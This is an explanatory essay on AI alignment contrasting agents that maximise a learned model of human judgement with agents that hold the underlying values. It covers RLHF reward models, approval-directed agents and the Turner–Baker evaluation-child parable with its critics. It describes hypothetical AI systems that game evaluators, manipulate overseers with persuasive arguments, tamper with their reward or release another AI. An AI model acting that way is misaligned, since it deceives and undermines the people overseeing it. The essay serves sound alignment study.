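# Maximising a learned model of human judgement versus holding the values it approximates

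## What it means to aim at a judgement or at the thing judged

An artificial agent that makes plans needs a way to tell better plans from worse ones. Its designers can try to give it a goal in the world, such as a cured patient or a correct proof, or they can have it pursue a good verdict from a stand-in for their own judgement, which may be a person, a checking program, or a model trained to predict what people would say. AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, has proposals of both types. The two types are easy to confuse because they lead to the same behaviour in ordinary circumstances.

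Suppose an owner tells one household robot to clean the living room and another to get her to judge it clean. On a normal afternoon both pick up the cups and vacuum, since cleaning the room is the easiest way to get the judgement. But if she never looks behind the sofa, the second robot has no reason to clean there, and if sweeping dust under the rug saves time, it has a reason to do that. If both robots become far more capable, both get better at removing dirt, but the second also finds other ways to get the judgement. It could dim the lights, spray scent or perhaps say something that convinces her the room is spotless while she stands in the mess, and its aim gives it no reason to avoid these methods.

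The first robot can also make mistakes, such as leaving a stain because it looks like part of the carpet's pattern. But it has no reason to seek out such mistakes, whereas the second robot has good reason to look for mistakes the owner makes.

An *evaluator* is a person, program or learned model that scores plans, actions or outputs (much of the literature says "grader"). A *learned evaluator* is a model trained on human judgements to predict what people would judge. The *intended value* is whatever the designers wanted the scores to track, here the clean room. A *grader-optimiser* is an agent whose main or only aim is a high output from an evaluator. A *value-holder* is an agent that chooses plans because it expects them to bring about the valued thing itself. An *adversarial input* is one that makes an evaluator give a score far above what the intended value warrants, like the wording that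 dazzles the owner.

An agent can use an evaluator without being a grader-optimiser. Someone who thinks of three restaurants and picks the most appealing one has graded three plans as a way to get a good dinner. A grader-optimiser would want the plan with the greatest possible appeal, whatever it contained, and that plan might involve hypnosis rather than food.

### Building an evaluator from comparisons

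Most learned evaluators for language models come out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, survey from a statistician's side. It starts from the observation that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So a language model produces two answers to the same prompt, a human annotator picks the better, and engineers collect many such choices. They then fit a *reward model*, which gives every answer a number, so that differences between the numbers predict the choices. The usual assumption about how numbers relate to choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

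$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the annotator preferred, $y_l$ the other answer, and $r$ the score. If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that each is equally likely to be preferred. A 1-point difference gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a 2-point difference gives it an 88% chance. Fitting means adjusting $r$ to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice, $r$ is a language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that produces a single number.

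The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. A score therefore has no natural zero and no level that means "good enough". It ranks an answer against others, and the annotators compared only the kind of answers that some model produced.

In a running example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that this was true as of its last update, and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator prefers the second answer, but the label doesn't show whether that was because it was right, because it was longer, or because it sounded careful. Thousands of comparisons improve the fit, but wherever correctness and a careful tone occur together in the data, the reward model has little basis for telling them apart.

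Even when annotators are honest and attentive, a learned evaluator can differ from the intended value before any agent is optimised against it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. The owner may give high marks to a robot that is running the vacuum cleaner, because vacuuming usually leads to clean floors. An evaluator that learns from her marks can then reward the vacuuming itself, and a robot that vacuums a clean floor all day will score well. Annotators also disagree with each other, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the target should be an average person's preferences, a subgroup's or each individual's.

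### Training signal, filter or aim

Engineers can use the same reward model in three ways, and much of the argument about grader-optimisation depends on which one a person has in mind.

A reward model can be a training signal. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Engineers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the language model may drift far away and exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving.

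The evaluator can serve as a filter. The language model writes, say, sixteen proposals without taking the evaluator into account, and the one with the best score is selected.

Alternatively, the trained agent can itself aim for a high score. While it works, it then chooses each plan based on the score it expects the evaluator to give.

Filtering by a score, training on it and pursuing it as a goal differ in where the search for high scores takes place and how much knowledge guides it. A filter can pass only what the generator has written. Among sixteen ordinary proposals the worst overestimate is probably modest, although the optimiser's curse (the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated) still applies. Training searches harder, over a great many updates, but it strengthens a trick only after the model has stumbled on it, and the resulting habit need not involve any idea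 of an evaluator. An agent that aims at the score can study the evaluator, work out a flaw that no training run ever rewarded, and exploit it deliberately. More capable agents are better at this, so making such an agent smarter makes the problem worse.

Many people have assumed that an agent trained on reward will come to want reward. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* records a dispute about this. The researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argued in 2022 that the conclusion needs premises too narrow to cover powerful future systems. The writer Gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

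The case for the first side rests on how the policy-gradient methods at issue work. The algorithm samples an action, reads its score and changes the network's weights so that whatever computation led to a well-scored action is more likely to run again in similar situations. The network does not receive the score as a prize. A robot that gets a high score for putting cups in the dishwasher gets better at noticing and carrying cups. If it wasn't thinking about scores before it acted, the update can't strengthen that kind of thinking.

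Training selects for high scores, but this does not show that the trained system aims at them. When a system is trained to clear a table, high scores go together with cups in the dishwasher and a clear table, so training selects for those just as strongly. Similarly, natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but most people do not organise their lives around leaving as many as they can.

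The argument has two limits. First, some algorithms do search for reward while they run. The game-playing program AlphaZero, for example, looks ahead through possible moves and picks those it expects to lead to a win, so it is natural to call winning its target. Second, language models have already read about rewards, graders and machines that seek reward before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about scoring may well be present from the start of that training, when a good score can reinforce them. The argument still supports a narrower but important claim, that training on a score does not by definition produce an agent that aims at the score, so whether it does in a given case is an empirical question.

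Direct preference optimisation, which Liu and colleagues also cover, illustrates the gap between a training signal and what the trained model aims at. It fits the language model to human comparisons in one step, without a separate reward model. People's judgements shape the result even though there is no reward model to exploit, and the language model could still end up aiming at an imagined reader's approval.

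### Fooling an evaluator without touching it

A grader-optimiser needs no access to any device, unlike the robot that often comes up in discussions of reward, which opens its own casing and writes a huge number into the memory cell that holds its score. That robot is tampering with a device, and a better-guarded device would prevent it.

Suppose the evaluator is a purely mathematical function that gives the rating the owner would assign a plan if she read a full description of it and thought for an hour. The function has a value for every possible description, even if she never reads one and no machine stores the ratings. For some descriptions that value is far too high, because a skilful text could mislead her within the hour. An agent that searches a wide enough range of descriptions for the highest value will tend to find those texts. Locks and encryption don't prevent this, because the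 agent exploits errors already in the function without altering it.

### Proposals that aim an agent at judgement

Researchers have deliberately proposed such designs because nobody can write down what people value. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, suggested that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the wider family of proposals *indirect normativity*. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) starts from the worry that "we may not know what we truly want". The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 14* summarises his answer as having designers specify a way to specify what they value and leave the hard intellectual work to the AI.

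The name was in use before the book came out. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) sets out a precise goal of this kind. As far as Christiano knew, it was the first exact specification that would not obviously end terribly, though he did not think it solved the control problem. *Indirect decision theory* gives the idea in one line: the utility of a possible world is how good I would judge that world to be after an idealised process of reflection.

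That line can be part of two quite different systems. One searches over everything it could do for whatever the idealised judge would rate highest, which makes it a grader-optimiser with an unusually wise grader. The other works out once what the idealised people would tell it to do, then does that and stops. In the second system, the idealised people write the plan rather than grade proposed plans, so nothing searches for plans that exploit their blind spots, though working out what they would say may be hopelessly hard.

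Two years after his formalisation, Christiano (2014) made a more practical proposal in *Approval directed agents*. He imagines a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. He does not try to bring about a future in which Hugh is pleased. If Arthur plays chess, he plays the moves Hugh would think good, so both Hugh's ability and his own limit how well he plays. Christiano accepted this limit. Hugh's deliberation is hypothetical, so it can run much longer than a busy person would have time for, and people could improve the overseer and the agent together.

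In return, he expected mistakes to be mild. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur becomes listless, and someone notices. If Arthur turns out smarter than Hugh expected, the only loss is some unused intelligence.

That last claim is doubtful. It seems fair when Arthur chooses among a handful of simple actions, where little could fool Hugh. But if an action is three paragraphs of English, the options include many that Hugh would misread, some of them in Arthur's favour. Christiano recognised a version of this problem, writing that Hugh might give high ratings to actions he does not understand and that an agent that maximises approval might find them. His remedy was to apply the rule to Arthur's thinking as well. Arthur would take each step of reasoning because Hugh would approve of it, and Hugh would not approve of a search for Hugh's errors. If that worked, Arthur would be much less of a grader-optimiser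 than his decision rule suggests.

Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, returns to the idea but rejects the training scheme that Christiano later built around it. He borrows a comparison from the researcher Abram Demski. An agent that maximises the output of its utility function will edit the function. The solution is to judge every plan by the current function, which scores "edit the function" poorly. Similarly, an agent that maximises a person's future verdict will manipulate the person, and the solution would be to judge plans by the standards she holds now, before any manipulation.

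Byrnes thinks human pride works somewhat like this. In his example, Alex admires a mentor who prizes honesty. Alex would love the mentor's praise, but when considering a plan to win it by deceit, Alex imagines the mentor disapproving and so tends to drop the plan.

The owner's present self cannot judge every plan, because Byrnes estimates that a useful system would need billions or trillions of plan evaluations. A learned model of her has to do the judging instead. Byrnes asks what happens when the model's judgements differ from hers, and how it could rate a plan that relies on physics she has never heard of. He says he does not know whether any of this leads to safe AI. A commenter on the post worried that if imagined approval drifts away from what is good, no feedback would correct it. Judging plans by the owner's present standards removes the motive to change her mind later, but it does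 not correct existing errors in those standards or in the model of them.

### What needs settling

A value-holder also acts on estimates that can be wrong, so it is unclear whether it fails in the same ways as a grader-optimiser, only more slowly. *Value learning* treats human judgements as evidence about what is valuable, not as the quantity to maximise, but an agent that learns values this way still ends up with a learned model, and it is not obvious what keeps it from exploiting that model's errors. Anyone who has to specify an evaluator anyway, as every company that trains on human comparisons must, also needs to know what to do in practice.

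Watching behaviour alone will not settle these questions, because the two cleaning robots behave the same way most of the time. A thought experiment can stipulate a motive and trace its consequences, but it cannot show that training ever produces that motive. Formal models and theorems give exact answers, but only for exactly defined agents, and no trained network is defined that way. In experiments, researchers can build an evaluator with known flaws and measure how an agent responds to them, though usually at a small scale. The records that companies publish about their frontier models cover systems people really use, but many things changed at once in those systems, and the motive behind an act must be inferred.

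## Thought experiments: the evaluation-child and the value-child

The main argument against building grader-optimisers began with a story about a schoolboy that Alex Turner and Garrett Baker published in 2022. Turner defended it in two further essays and in long exchanges with readers. Those exchanges contain most of the arguments on both sides.

A boy has been goofing off and getting into trouble. His mother wants him to take his education seriously and have a good life. For the sake of argument, she can install one motive in him. She could make him care intensely about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work and good behaviour, which gives *evaluation-child*. Or she could make him care about working hard and behaving well, which gives *value-child*.

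Each day the boy chooses a plan. Evaluation-child uses a mental model of his mother to score each plan he thinks of. The model predicts the plan's consequences, gives one mark for hard work and another for good behaviour, and adds them up. He then carries out the plan with the highest score. Value-child decides without such a model. If he predicts that a plan will have him slacking off, he doesn't want to do it, so he drops it.

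### How the two boys come apart

At first nobody could tell them apart. Both do their homework and the mother starts to relax.

Then evaluation-child gets a bit smarter. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher and, without noticing it, rates any plan that involves the gym teacher slightly higher. An accurate model of her has the same bias, so the boy works a little less and spends a little more time near the gym. He is still acting on the motive she instilled, because he wants good marks from his model of her and this is an easy way to get them.

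As he gets smarter still, he starts to study the model. He writes out roughly how it assigns marks and finds flaws in it. A good day normally scores 8 or 9, but he may find that drawing a certain string of scribbles on an unused blackboard, with his head tilted 63 degrees to the left, scores 10 million, in which case he will spend the day doing that.

With superhuman intelligence he could compose an argument so persuasive that the model returns the largest number it can hold, and his plans would no longer include schoolwork. Turner and Baker add that he might need fewer steps to write and release another AI to do the persuading than to compose the argument himself. Suppose he has 10 options at each of 100 steps, the argument takes 50 steps and the rogue AI takes 40. The argument leaves 50 steps free, so it appears in about $10^{50}$ plans, while the rogue AI leaves 60 free and appears in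 about $10^{60}$. As long as the spare steps don't lower the score, a boy who picked at random among the top-scoring plans would almost certainly release the AI. These step counts are made up, and the conclusion reverses if the argument takes fewer steps than the AI.

As value-child grows up, he notices that his values could drift and that this would lead to less hard work, so he takes precautions. He still sometimes eats too much candy and ends up liking it more than he intended. Once he is superhuman, a lot may depend on exactly what "working hard" means to him, and Turner and Baker accept that something may then go badly wrong. But he has no reason to look for the blackboard trick, because he can see that scribbling isn't work.

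### What the argument needs

The story has three premises: the agent can choose among a huge number of plans, the evaluator gives some of them marks they don't deserve, and the agent gains from those mistakes. It helps to write down when this leads to a bad outcome. Let $G(p)$ be the evaluator's mark for plan $p$, let $S$ be the plans the agent is able to find, and let $B$ be the plans that are bad by the designers' own lights. A grader-optimiser picks the plan in $S$ with the highest $G$. Ties aside, it picks a bad one exactly when

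$$\max_{p \in S \cap B} G(p) \; > \; \max_{p \in S \setminus B} G(p)$$

So some bad plan that this agent can find has to outscore every good plan it can find. It isn't enough that the evaluator makes mistakes or that there are many plans.

Turner and Baker expect this to happen for any evaluator people can write down. The evaluator might be a panel of enhanced humans who think for 5,000 years about how many diamonds a plan will produce. Some possible sequence of actions impairs the panel, so that they stop early and write down an enormous number. If the evaluator is a formula that counts diamond crystals in the world a hundred years from now, a plan could produce a brief glut in year one hundred, exploit a fault in the prediction, or fill the world with something the formula wrongly counts. If the score is how strongly the agent's own concept of a diamond responds, some objects will probably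 activate that concept more than diamonds do.

Looking at one more option can do harm if the option can corrupt the judgement you would use to turn it down. In everyday life looking seems harmless, because you can always say no. This is the optimiser's curse in its strongest form, since the agent searches for overestimates rather than just coming across them by chance.

Wei Dai, a reader, said that as a member of the panel he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully upgrading himself and his AI helpers. If he still wasn't sure he could judge the plan safely, he would return an error without looking at it. Turner answered that the plan would still succeed unless this procedure is a perfectly robust function. This claim is too strong, because by the inequality above the procedure can have faults as long as the agent can't find them. Still, a panel that returns an error whenever it is unsure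 may approve very little that people couldn't have planned themselves.

Turner and Baker doubt the more common hope that the evaluator can stay ahead because judging plans is easier than inventing them. They think judging is easier only when the inventor isn't trying to fool the judge. They are about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an agent of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter. Both figures are based on a strong hunch rather than a calculation.

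### Diamonds, flowers and a strawberry

Turner and Baker point out that the parable works just as well for simple goals, although people often attribute the difficulty of alignment to the complexity of human values. They list making diamonds, petting dogs, planting flowers, moving a single strawberry and playing tic-tac-toe. In every case, they think, a superintelligent agent that searches over real-world plans for the best verdict will exploit the evaluator. An agent can understand what it means to pick five flowers and still manipulate your verdict on whether it picked them.

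A reader offered a counterexample to Turner's claim. Suppose an evaluator gives 1 to the plan of sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 to every other plan. An agent that maximises this score will sit down and chew gum. Turner accepted the point and narrowed his claim. He said nobody knows how to design an agent that searches over all real-world plans and picks one that both does what its designers wanted and is one they couldn't have specified themselves. If the designers only list acceptable plans, the agent can't fool the evaluator.

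The narrowed claim about simple goals needs a qualification, because tic-tac-toe belongs on the list only if the judge is fallible and the agent can act on the wider world. A program that checks nine squares for three crosses in a row makes no mistakes, and an agent limited to legal moves can satisfy it only by winning. Turner makes a similar point elsewhere. He expects the problem to be mild when the agent has only a few possible actions, and he thinks it is probably far harder to construct an emotionally manipulative position in the video game Dota 2 than a manipulative state of the real world. So the simplicity of the goal matters less than how much the evaluator has to judge, and a simple goal in an open-ended world can be as bad as a complicated one.

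### Two parts at cross purposes

Turner and Baker also appeal to the *non-adversarial principle* from earlier writing on alignment. It begins, "We should not be constructing a computation that is trying to hurt us." Even if the computation never finds a way to do harm, running it wastes computing power, just as a toaster would waste electricity if it had a tiny refrigerator to cool the bread while an element heated it.

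On this view, one part of a grader-optimiser looks for ways to fool the evaluator, another part tries to prevent this, and the designers hope the second part wins. Turner compares this to creating a superintelligent sociopath who cares only about making toasters, then arranging the world so that the only way to make toasters is to make diamonds. Such a design might work, but there seems to be no good reason to build it.

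Charles Foster, who had commented on Turner and Baker's draft, gave a reason why an agent itself should dislike exhaustive search. An agent that runs through all plans considers what would happen if it carried out each one, but never what would happen if it used a particular method to look for plans. If it did, it would see that exhaustive search is bound to turn up a plan that fools its evaluator, and it would search another way.

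The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who became Turner's main critic, disagreed that a grader-optimiser works against itself. He argued that an agent that wants only a high score gets what it wants by tricking the evaluator. His example was AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an agent with unlimited computing power that maximises a reward it receives from outside. AIXI wouldn't do better by its own standard if it stopped pursuing reward. Foster agreed that he had claimed too much.

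That leaves a conflict between the agent and the people who built the evaluator, which Turner said was the conflict he had in mind. But Shah saw the same conflict when people try to give an AI goals of its own, because they work constantly to make those goals match what they want while the AI pursues whatever goals it ended up with. The non-adversarial principle therefore favours value-child only if value-child avoids this conflict, which needs a separate argument.

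### Does the value-child escape?

Turner's case rests on an unusual account of values. He thinks of a value as a bundle of influences on decisions, formed by past rewards and each active only in some situations. He calls this bundle a *shard*. Someone who values candy has thousands of small dispositions, such as grabbing candy when they see it, making it a subgoal when they are hungry and a half-formed plan could include it, and salivating when they are hungry and hear the word.

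From this Turner argues that values don't have to be perfect. If you remove the salivating, the person still values candy. Two pupils who care about school will probably both do well, even if one cares slightly more about grades and practises test-taking tricks, while the other cares slightly more about learning and forgets a quiz because she is absorbed in a physics book. Turner thinks even an ugly disposition can be survivable, and imagines a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If he knows this about himself and isn't there now, he can stay away and try to get rid of the trait. An evaluator has much less room for error, because one hugely overrated plan is enough to cause failure if the agent is looking for it.

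A second thought experiment makes the same contrast. One fanatic loves pink diamonds and another loves white ones. Turner expects the superintelligent version of either to make diamonds, but he doesn't expect this of an AI that wants high *evaluations* of diamond production. All three motivations differ somewhat from a pure love of diamonds, so he concludes that the kind of difference matters.

He next claims that values steer the search for plans rather than being what the search tries to maximise. A candy lover, for example, isn't trying to maximise some internal measure of candy. The input that made her candy-related neurons fire fastest would probably be some bizarre pattern, and finding it wouldn't get her any candy.

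Turner illustrates this with a detailed account of value-child's first morning at school. The child's friends start talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that if he stays, he will still be thinking about the game in maths, and will daydream and learn less, so his new concern for hard work counts against staying. He looks for a way out and asks a classmate about problem 3 on the homework. He ends up with a hard-working plan because of how he thinks, without ever searching for the plan he would rate as the most hard-working.

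Turner then argues that an agent able to reflect on its own thinking will try not to fool itself. The agent's values influence its decisions about what to think about next, as they do its other decisions. Suppose a plan would trick a diamond-loving AI if the AI worked through it in detail. In Turner's notation, the plan itself would score the maximum, but *thinking the plan through* scores −1, because the AI can predict that it would end up deceived and with fewer diamonds. So it thinks about better ways to make diamonds instead.

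Vivek Hebbar, another reader, put a similar idea more formally. Suppose the agent's working judgement, $\text{Eval}$, is an attempt to approximate some ideal standard $U$, and the agent uses $\text{Eval}$ to rate the plan "search very widely and do whatever $\text{Eval}$ rates highest". If $\text{Eval}$ accounts reasonably well for its own weaknesses, it will rate this plan poorly, because the option that wins the search would be expected to score high on $\text{Eval}$ and low on $U$. Turner liked this, though he doubted that people have any ideal standard behind their shards.

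Turner also conceded that value-child can be deceived. A reader, tailcalled, imagined the boy picking up some popular neuroscience, deciding that brain surgery would make him more hard-working, and asking a friend to operate. The friend can't do this safely, and the boy dies. Turner agreed that this could happen and that the boy would be overestimating a plan. He also expected value-child to be fooled if someone who wanted him to work less controlled everything he saw. Even the parts of one mind can mislead each other. For example, a person's taste for luxury can lead them to see a golden laptop as a boost to the economy, so that it appeals to their altruism too. Turner claims only that value-child doesn't look for such mistakes and would rather not make them.

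Wei Dai thought this was too little protection. Humans supposedly work the way Turner describes, yet they keep inventing or joining cults and crazy ideologies, often while sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might run into more dangerous ideas than people do. Turner replied that most such cases involve someone optimising ideas to win converts. He became somewhat more worried about how common dangerous thoughts are, but said this did not change his point about grader-optimisers.

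It leaves that point intact but weakens the one about reflection. Value-child can avoid the Fortnite conversation because he knows from experience what such conversations do to him. He has no such experience of a kind of mistake nobody has made before, and a superhuman agent would spend much of its time thinking thoughts nobody has had before.

Another reader disputed the claim that values only steer behaviour. Suppose a pandemic closes the school and value-child is sent lessons on a tropical island, where his grandmother bakes him cakes all day and never scolds him. The situations that used to trigger his good habits are gone. To keep working, he has to notice that he values hard work, make it an explicit goal and plan for it. He can then maximise that goal. The reader expected very capable and reflective agents to do this with all their values, the way a kind person might reason from "don't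 kill" and "cheer people up" to an extreme utilitarianism that violates both.

If that is right, the feature that protects value-child fades as he gets smarter. Turner expects smart agents to plan, and he expects sudden changes in behaviour when the balance between shards shifts, which he calls a key source of danger. But he denies that planning has to turn into maximising a fixed score over all possible plans. We can't settle this with the parable, because the answer depends on how minds change as they become more capable.

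### The almost-value-child

Shah's main question was how the mother got a value-child rather than an *almost-value-child*, who values doing challenging things that require hard work. This child enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. He works hard all day and hasn't fooled anyone, but he isn't getting the education his mother wanted for him.

Turner replied that an agent doesn't need perfect values. People keep loving their mothers, for example, without having an exact value for it. He thought many of the familiar arguments that a small flaw leads to disaster assume an agent that is searching for flaws in an evaluator.

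Shah said this addressed the wrong kind of flaw. He was worried that the trainers would reward the wrong thing, not that a disposition would be missing. For example, the AI might hold up a picture of diamonds, and the trainers might mistake it for real diamonds and reward the AI, which would then favour plans that produce pictures of diamonds. Or they might reward the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", which did lead to diamonds during training, and the AI might later fill the universe with clear quartz. On Turner's own account, values do the optimising, so an agent with a wrong value would use all of its intelligence to pursue it.

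Turner and Shah are closer here than they sound. Turner's examples weaken or delete some dispositions, but the ones that remain are still pointed at candy. He says that if you replaced "candy" with "flower" throughout, you would get someone who eats flowers when hungry. Shah's examples are replacements of that sort. So both think that a value can safely lose some of its dispositions, and that pointing it at the wrong object is dangerous. They disagree about how often training will point a value at the wrong object, and neither had data on this.

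Some near-misses might not involve a mistake in training. One reader pointed out that "value humans" is vague where precision matters. An AI with that value might keep everyone alive but comatose, or kill everyone and preserve their history.

Several years before his essay on approval-directed agents, Byrnes described the situation from the designer's point of view. The designer wants diamonds *as the designer understands them*. A value-holder pursues diamonds as the AI understands them, and a grader-optimiser pursues diamonds as the evaluator understands them. Either understanding can differ from the designer's. When it does, the designer sees an AI exploiting an edge case, while the value-holding AI sees a great new way to make lots of diamonds and is content with the result. In Byrnes's view, the conflict that Turner wanted to remove still exists, but the story leaves it out because it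 no longer mentions the designer.

Turner replied to this sort of argument that a difference in values doesn't automatically make an agent search for options where the values disagree. If he likes latte and his child likes mocha, the child isn't searching for drinks that the child rates highly and he rates poorly. But he accepted that an AI that values paperclips will systematically choose plans that are terrible for humans. He attributed this to the AI taking power and resources away from people, not to the optimiser's curse. The outcome is equally bad for humans under either explanation, but the explanation affects which remedies might help.

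Byrnes also thought Turner was really objecting to *simple, static* graders, which nobody updates, which can't consider whether a plan seems sketchy, and which have to grade an enormous range of possible plans. An evaluator built from a billion patterns, each with a grade attached, could lose a few without much harm, just as the candy lover can lose a disposition. After they talked, Turner blamed much of the disagreement on his own unclear writing and limited the term "grader-optimiser" to agents whose only main aim is a high grade. Such an agent has a reason to look for unusual plans, even if a complex evaluator may handle ordinary ones well with some patterns missing.

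### Impure diamonds

Shah's next case was an AI that really does value diamonds. It has fleets of factories and finds a process that saves energy but leaves some impurities. At its scale, even a 0.001% improvement is massive. The AI doesn't know how impure a stone can be before it stops being a diamond, so it puts effort into examining its concept of a diamond. Shah said one could just as well describe this as a search for efficiency that keeps attacking the concept, and an agent that has to harden the concept in defence. He asked how that differs from a grader-optimiser and its evaluator.

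Foster answered that everything this AI does, including how it thinks about its own concepts, comes from wanting to make diamonds. So it treats the doubtful case as a hazard and looks for savings that don't raise the question. It might decide that 99.9% purity is acceptable, but only after finding a way to commit itself never to lower the threshold again. He guessed, with low confidence, that it would end up tolerating about as much impurity as it understood to be acceptable when it first formed the concept.

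Shah replied that a reflective grader-optimiser is careful in the same way. In one of Turner's examples, a man called Bill only wants to *believe* that he has acquired real diamonds, by any means. Bill won't start making diamonds, but before he puts electrodes in his brain, he might well study neuroscience and consciousness, in case the person who feels triumphant afterwards isn't him. His goal is coherent and looks like an error only to someone who wanted diamonds.

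Shah is right that "error" needs a standard, and that for Bill the standard comes from outside. But Foster made a distinction that shows what does separate the two agents. Suppose the evaluator works in two steps: it predicts the outcome $\hat{o}(p)$ of a plan and then scores that outcome, so that

$$G(p) = s\big(\hat{o}(p)\big)$$

An agent that wants the *actual* outcome to have a high score $s$ has reason to correct mistakes in the prediction, because a plan whose predicted score is wrongly high won't achieve what it wants. Foster would no longer call this agent a grader-optimiser. A grader-optimiser wants $G(p)$ to be high, so a mistaken prediction serves its goal if the mistake raises $G(p)$.

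So making an agent care about outcomes removes its reason to exploit mistakes about *what will happen*, but doesn't correct mistakes in $s$, which are about *what is worth having*. The blackboard scribbles depend on the first kind of mistake, since no plan made of scribbles involves any hard work. The almost-value-child and the quartz-maker have the second kind, which predicting consequences more accurately won't correct.

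### An evaluator that is robust enough

Shah also said that an evaluator can make mistakes as long as the agent it faces can't exploit them. The inequality supports this, since $S$ contains only what this agent can find.

Shah had in mind a much better informed evaluator than the mother in the parable. An evaluator who sees only an instruction to synthesise a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond can hardly tell what the plan is for. Shah would let the evaluator see all the reasoning that led to the plan, and perhaps the agent's whole training history. The evaluator could also reject any plan that makes the agent much smarter without improving the evaluator to match, and approve plans that make the evaluator wiser.

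Foster pointed out, and Shah agreed, that at least one of these careful plans has to score higher than *every* plan that tricks the evaluator. Otherwise the agent will use a trick, however well the careful plans score. The evaluator has to meet this condition again each time the agent becomes more capable and $S$ grows. Turner and Baker doubt that it can, while Shah thinks a competent evaluator might. The parable is not evidence for either side, because the mother's weaknesses are fixed and only the child improves.

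### How an agent thinks and how it came to think that way

Partway through the exchange, Foster noticed that people were answering two different questions: how the finished agent should think, such as whether it should seek high marks or pursue diamonds, and how to produce an agent that thinks that way. Turner and Baker wrote about the first, and said they had no objection to using an evaluator in training to make an agent care about diamonds. Shah replied that the outcome is what matters, and that it depends on both.

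Foster argued that value-holders still have the advantage. To get diamonds from a grader-optimiser, people have to make both an agent that pursues high marks from an evaluator and an evaluator that the agent can't exploit. With a value-holder, they only have to make an agent that pursues diamonds. Either agent has to learn the right concept, and he saw no reason why "diamond" should be harder to teach than "what the evaluator would say".

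Shah thought this way of counting was misleading, because both tasks depend on whether people can accurately judge what the AI comes up with. If they can, they already have a robust evaluator. Otherwise, they will reward the wrong thoughts in training and end up with something like the almost-value-child. He admitted that the argument was loose, since an 80% solution might be enough to instil a value, while a grader-optimiser might need more than 99%.

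Trainers who want to instil a value need to judge the agent only during training, when it may still be fairly weak. An evaluator that serves as the agent's goal has to keep judging well for as long as the agent runs, whatever the agent later learns. Shah replied that a value-holder isn't obviously safe after training either. He thinks that if people could edit their own brains, several of them would destroy themselves through lack of caution. So a value-holder also needs lasting good judgement, but it has a motive to use that judgement to guard against its own mistakes.

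The two questions were hard to separate. Turner had sketched a value-holding planner in a few lines of code. It starts with the plan of doing nothing, draws five possible changes, accepts one if it leads to more predicted diamonds, and repeats. Shah said this looked like an ordinary planner increasing an evaluator's output, and asked what change would make it a grader-optimiser. Turner first proposed replacing the score "number of diamonds" with "output of the diamond evaluator" and leaving the rest of the code the same.

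Turner then said that the two agents' suggestions would also come from different sources. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman think of different plans, as well as rating plans differently. Similarly, an agent rewarded in training for high marks will think of ideas like "study how the evaluator works", while one rewarded for diamonds will think of ideas about diamonds. Shah accepted this, and pointed out that the difference in safety then comes from the history of rewards, which Turner's comparison of the two kinds of agent had left out. Turner acknowledged that he had no definition that fully captured the distinction he was after.

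Near the end Turner guessed at where the two of them stood:

| Task | Turner | Shah, as Turner guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Give an agent the motive of a grader-optimiser | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Give an agent the motive of a value-holder | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Get good outcomes from that grader-optimiser | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Get good outcomes from that value-holder | Hard | Hard |

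Foster came to think that value-holders are more promising, though not obviously so. Shah thought it was unclear, and his reason for not ruling out evaluators was that people often don't know what they want. An evaluator can report that it doesn't yet know whether diamonds or sapphires are better, and that the best plan for now is one that helps to find out. To instil a value, trainers have to choose which stone to reward. Foster replied that trainers don't need a precise definition, since human feedback has taught an agent to do a backflip without one. But those trainers could recognise a backflip, and Shah was thinking of cases where people can't yet recognise the right answer.

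### Which premises carry the conclusion

The size of the plan space matters less to the argument than Turner and Baker suggest. A vast space makes it likely that overrated plans exist, but evaluation-child goes wrong because he wants them and can find them. The conclusion follows if both of those things are true and the evaluator rates some bad plan above all the good ones. Nobody in these exchanges disputed that. Shah called it an important argument about agents that search for the highest-scoring plan, and disagreed only with the advice never to build such an agent.

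Value-child's good outcome depends much more on what the story assumes. His mother succeeds in giving him the right value, while evaluation-child's mother gives her son a flawed evaluator. If the evaluator had no flaws that evaluation-child could find, he would turn out fine too, and if value-child's values were slightly off, his outcome would depend on how they were off. A fairer comparison would give both mothers the same skill and the same blind spots, and ask which boy suffers more from his mother's mistakes. Foster's two-step evaluator suggests that value-child does better when the mistakes are about consequences, but nothing in the parable favours him when they are about what is worth having.

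One coherent thought experiment is enough to show that two things can differ. The blackboard example makes it hard to maintain that an agent which perfectly pursues someone's judgement of hard work must be pursuing hard work. But Turner and Baker made up the figures of 10 million and 63 degrees, and a thought experiment can't show how many such flaws a real evaluator has or how hard an agent must search to find one.

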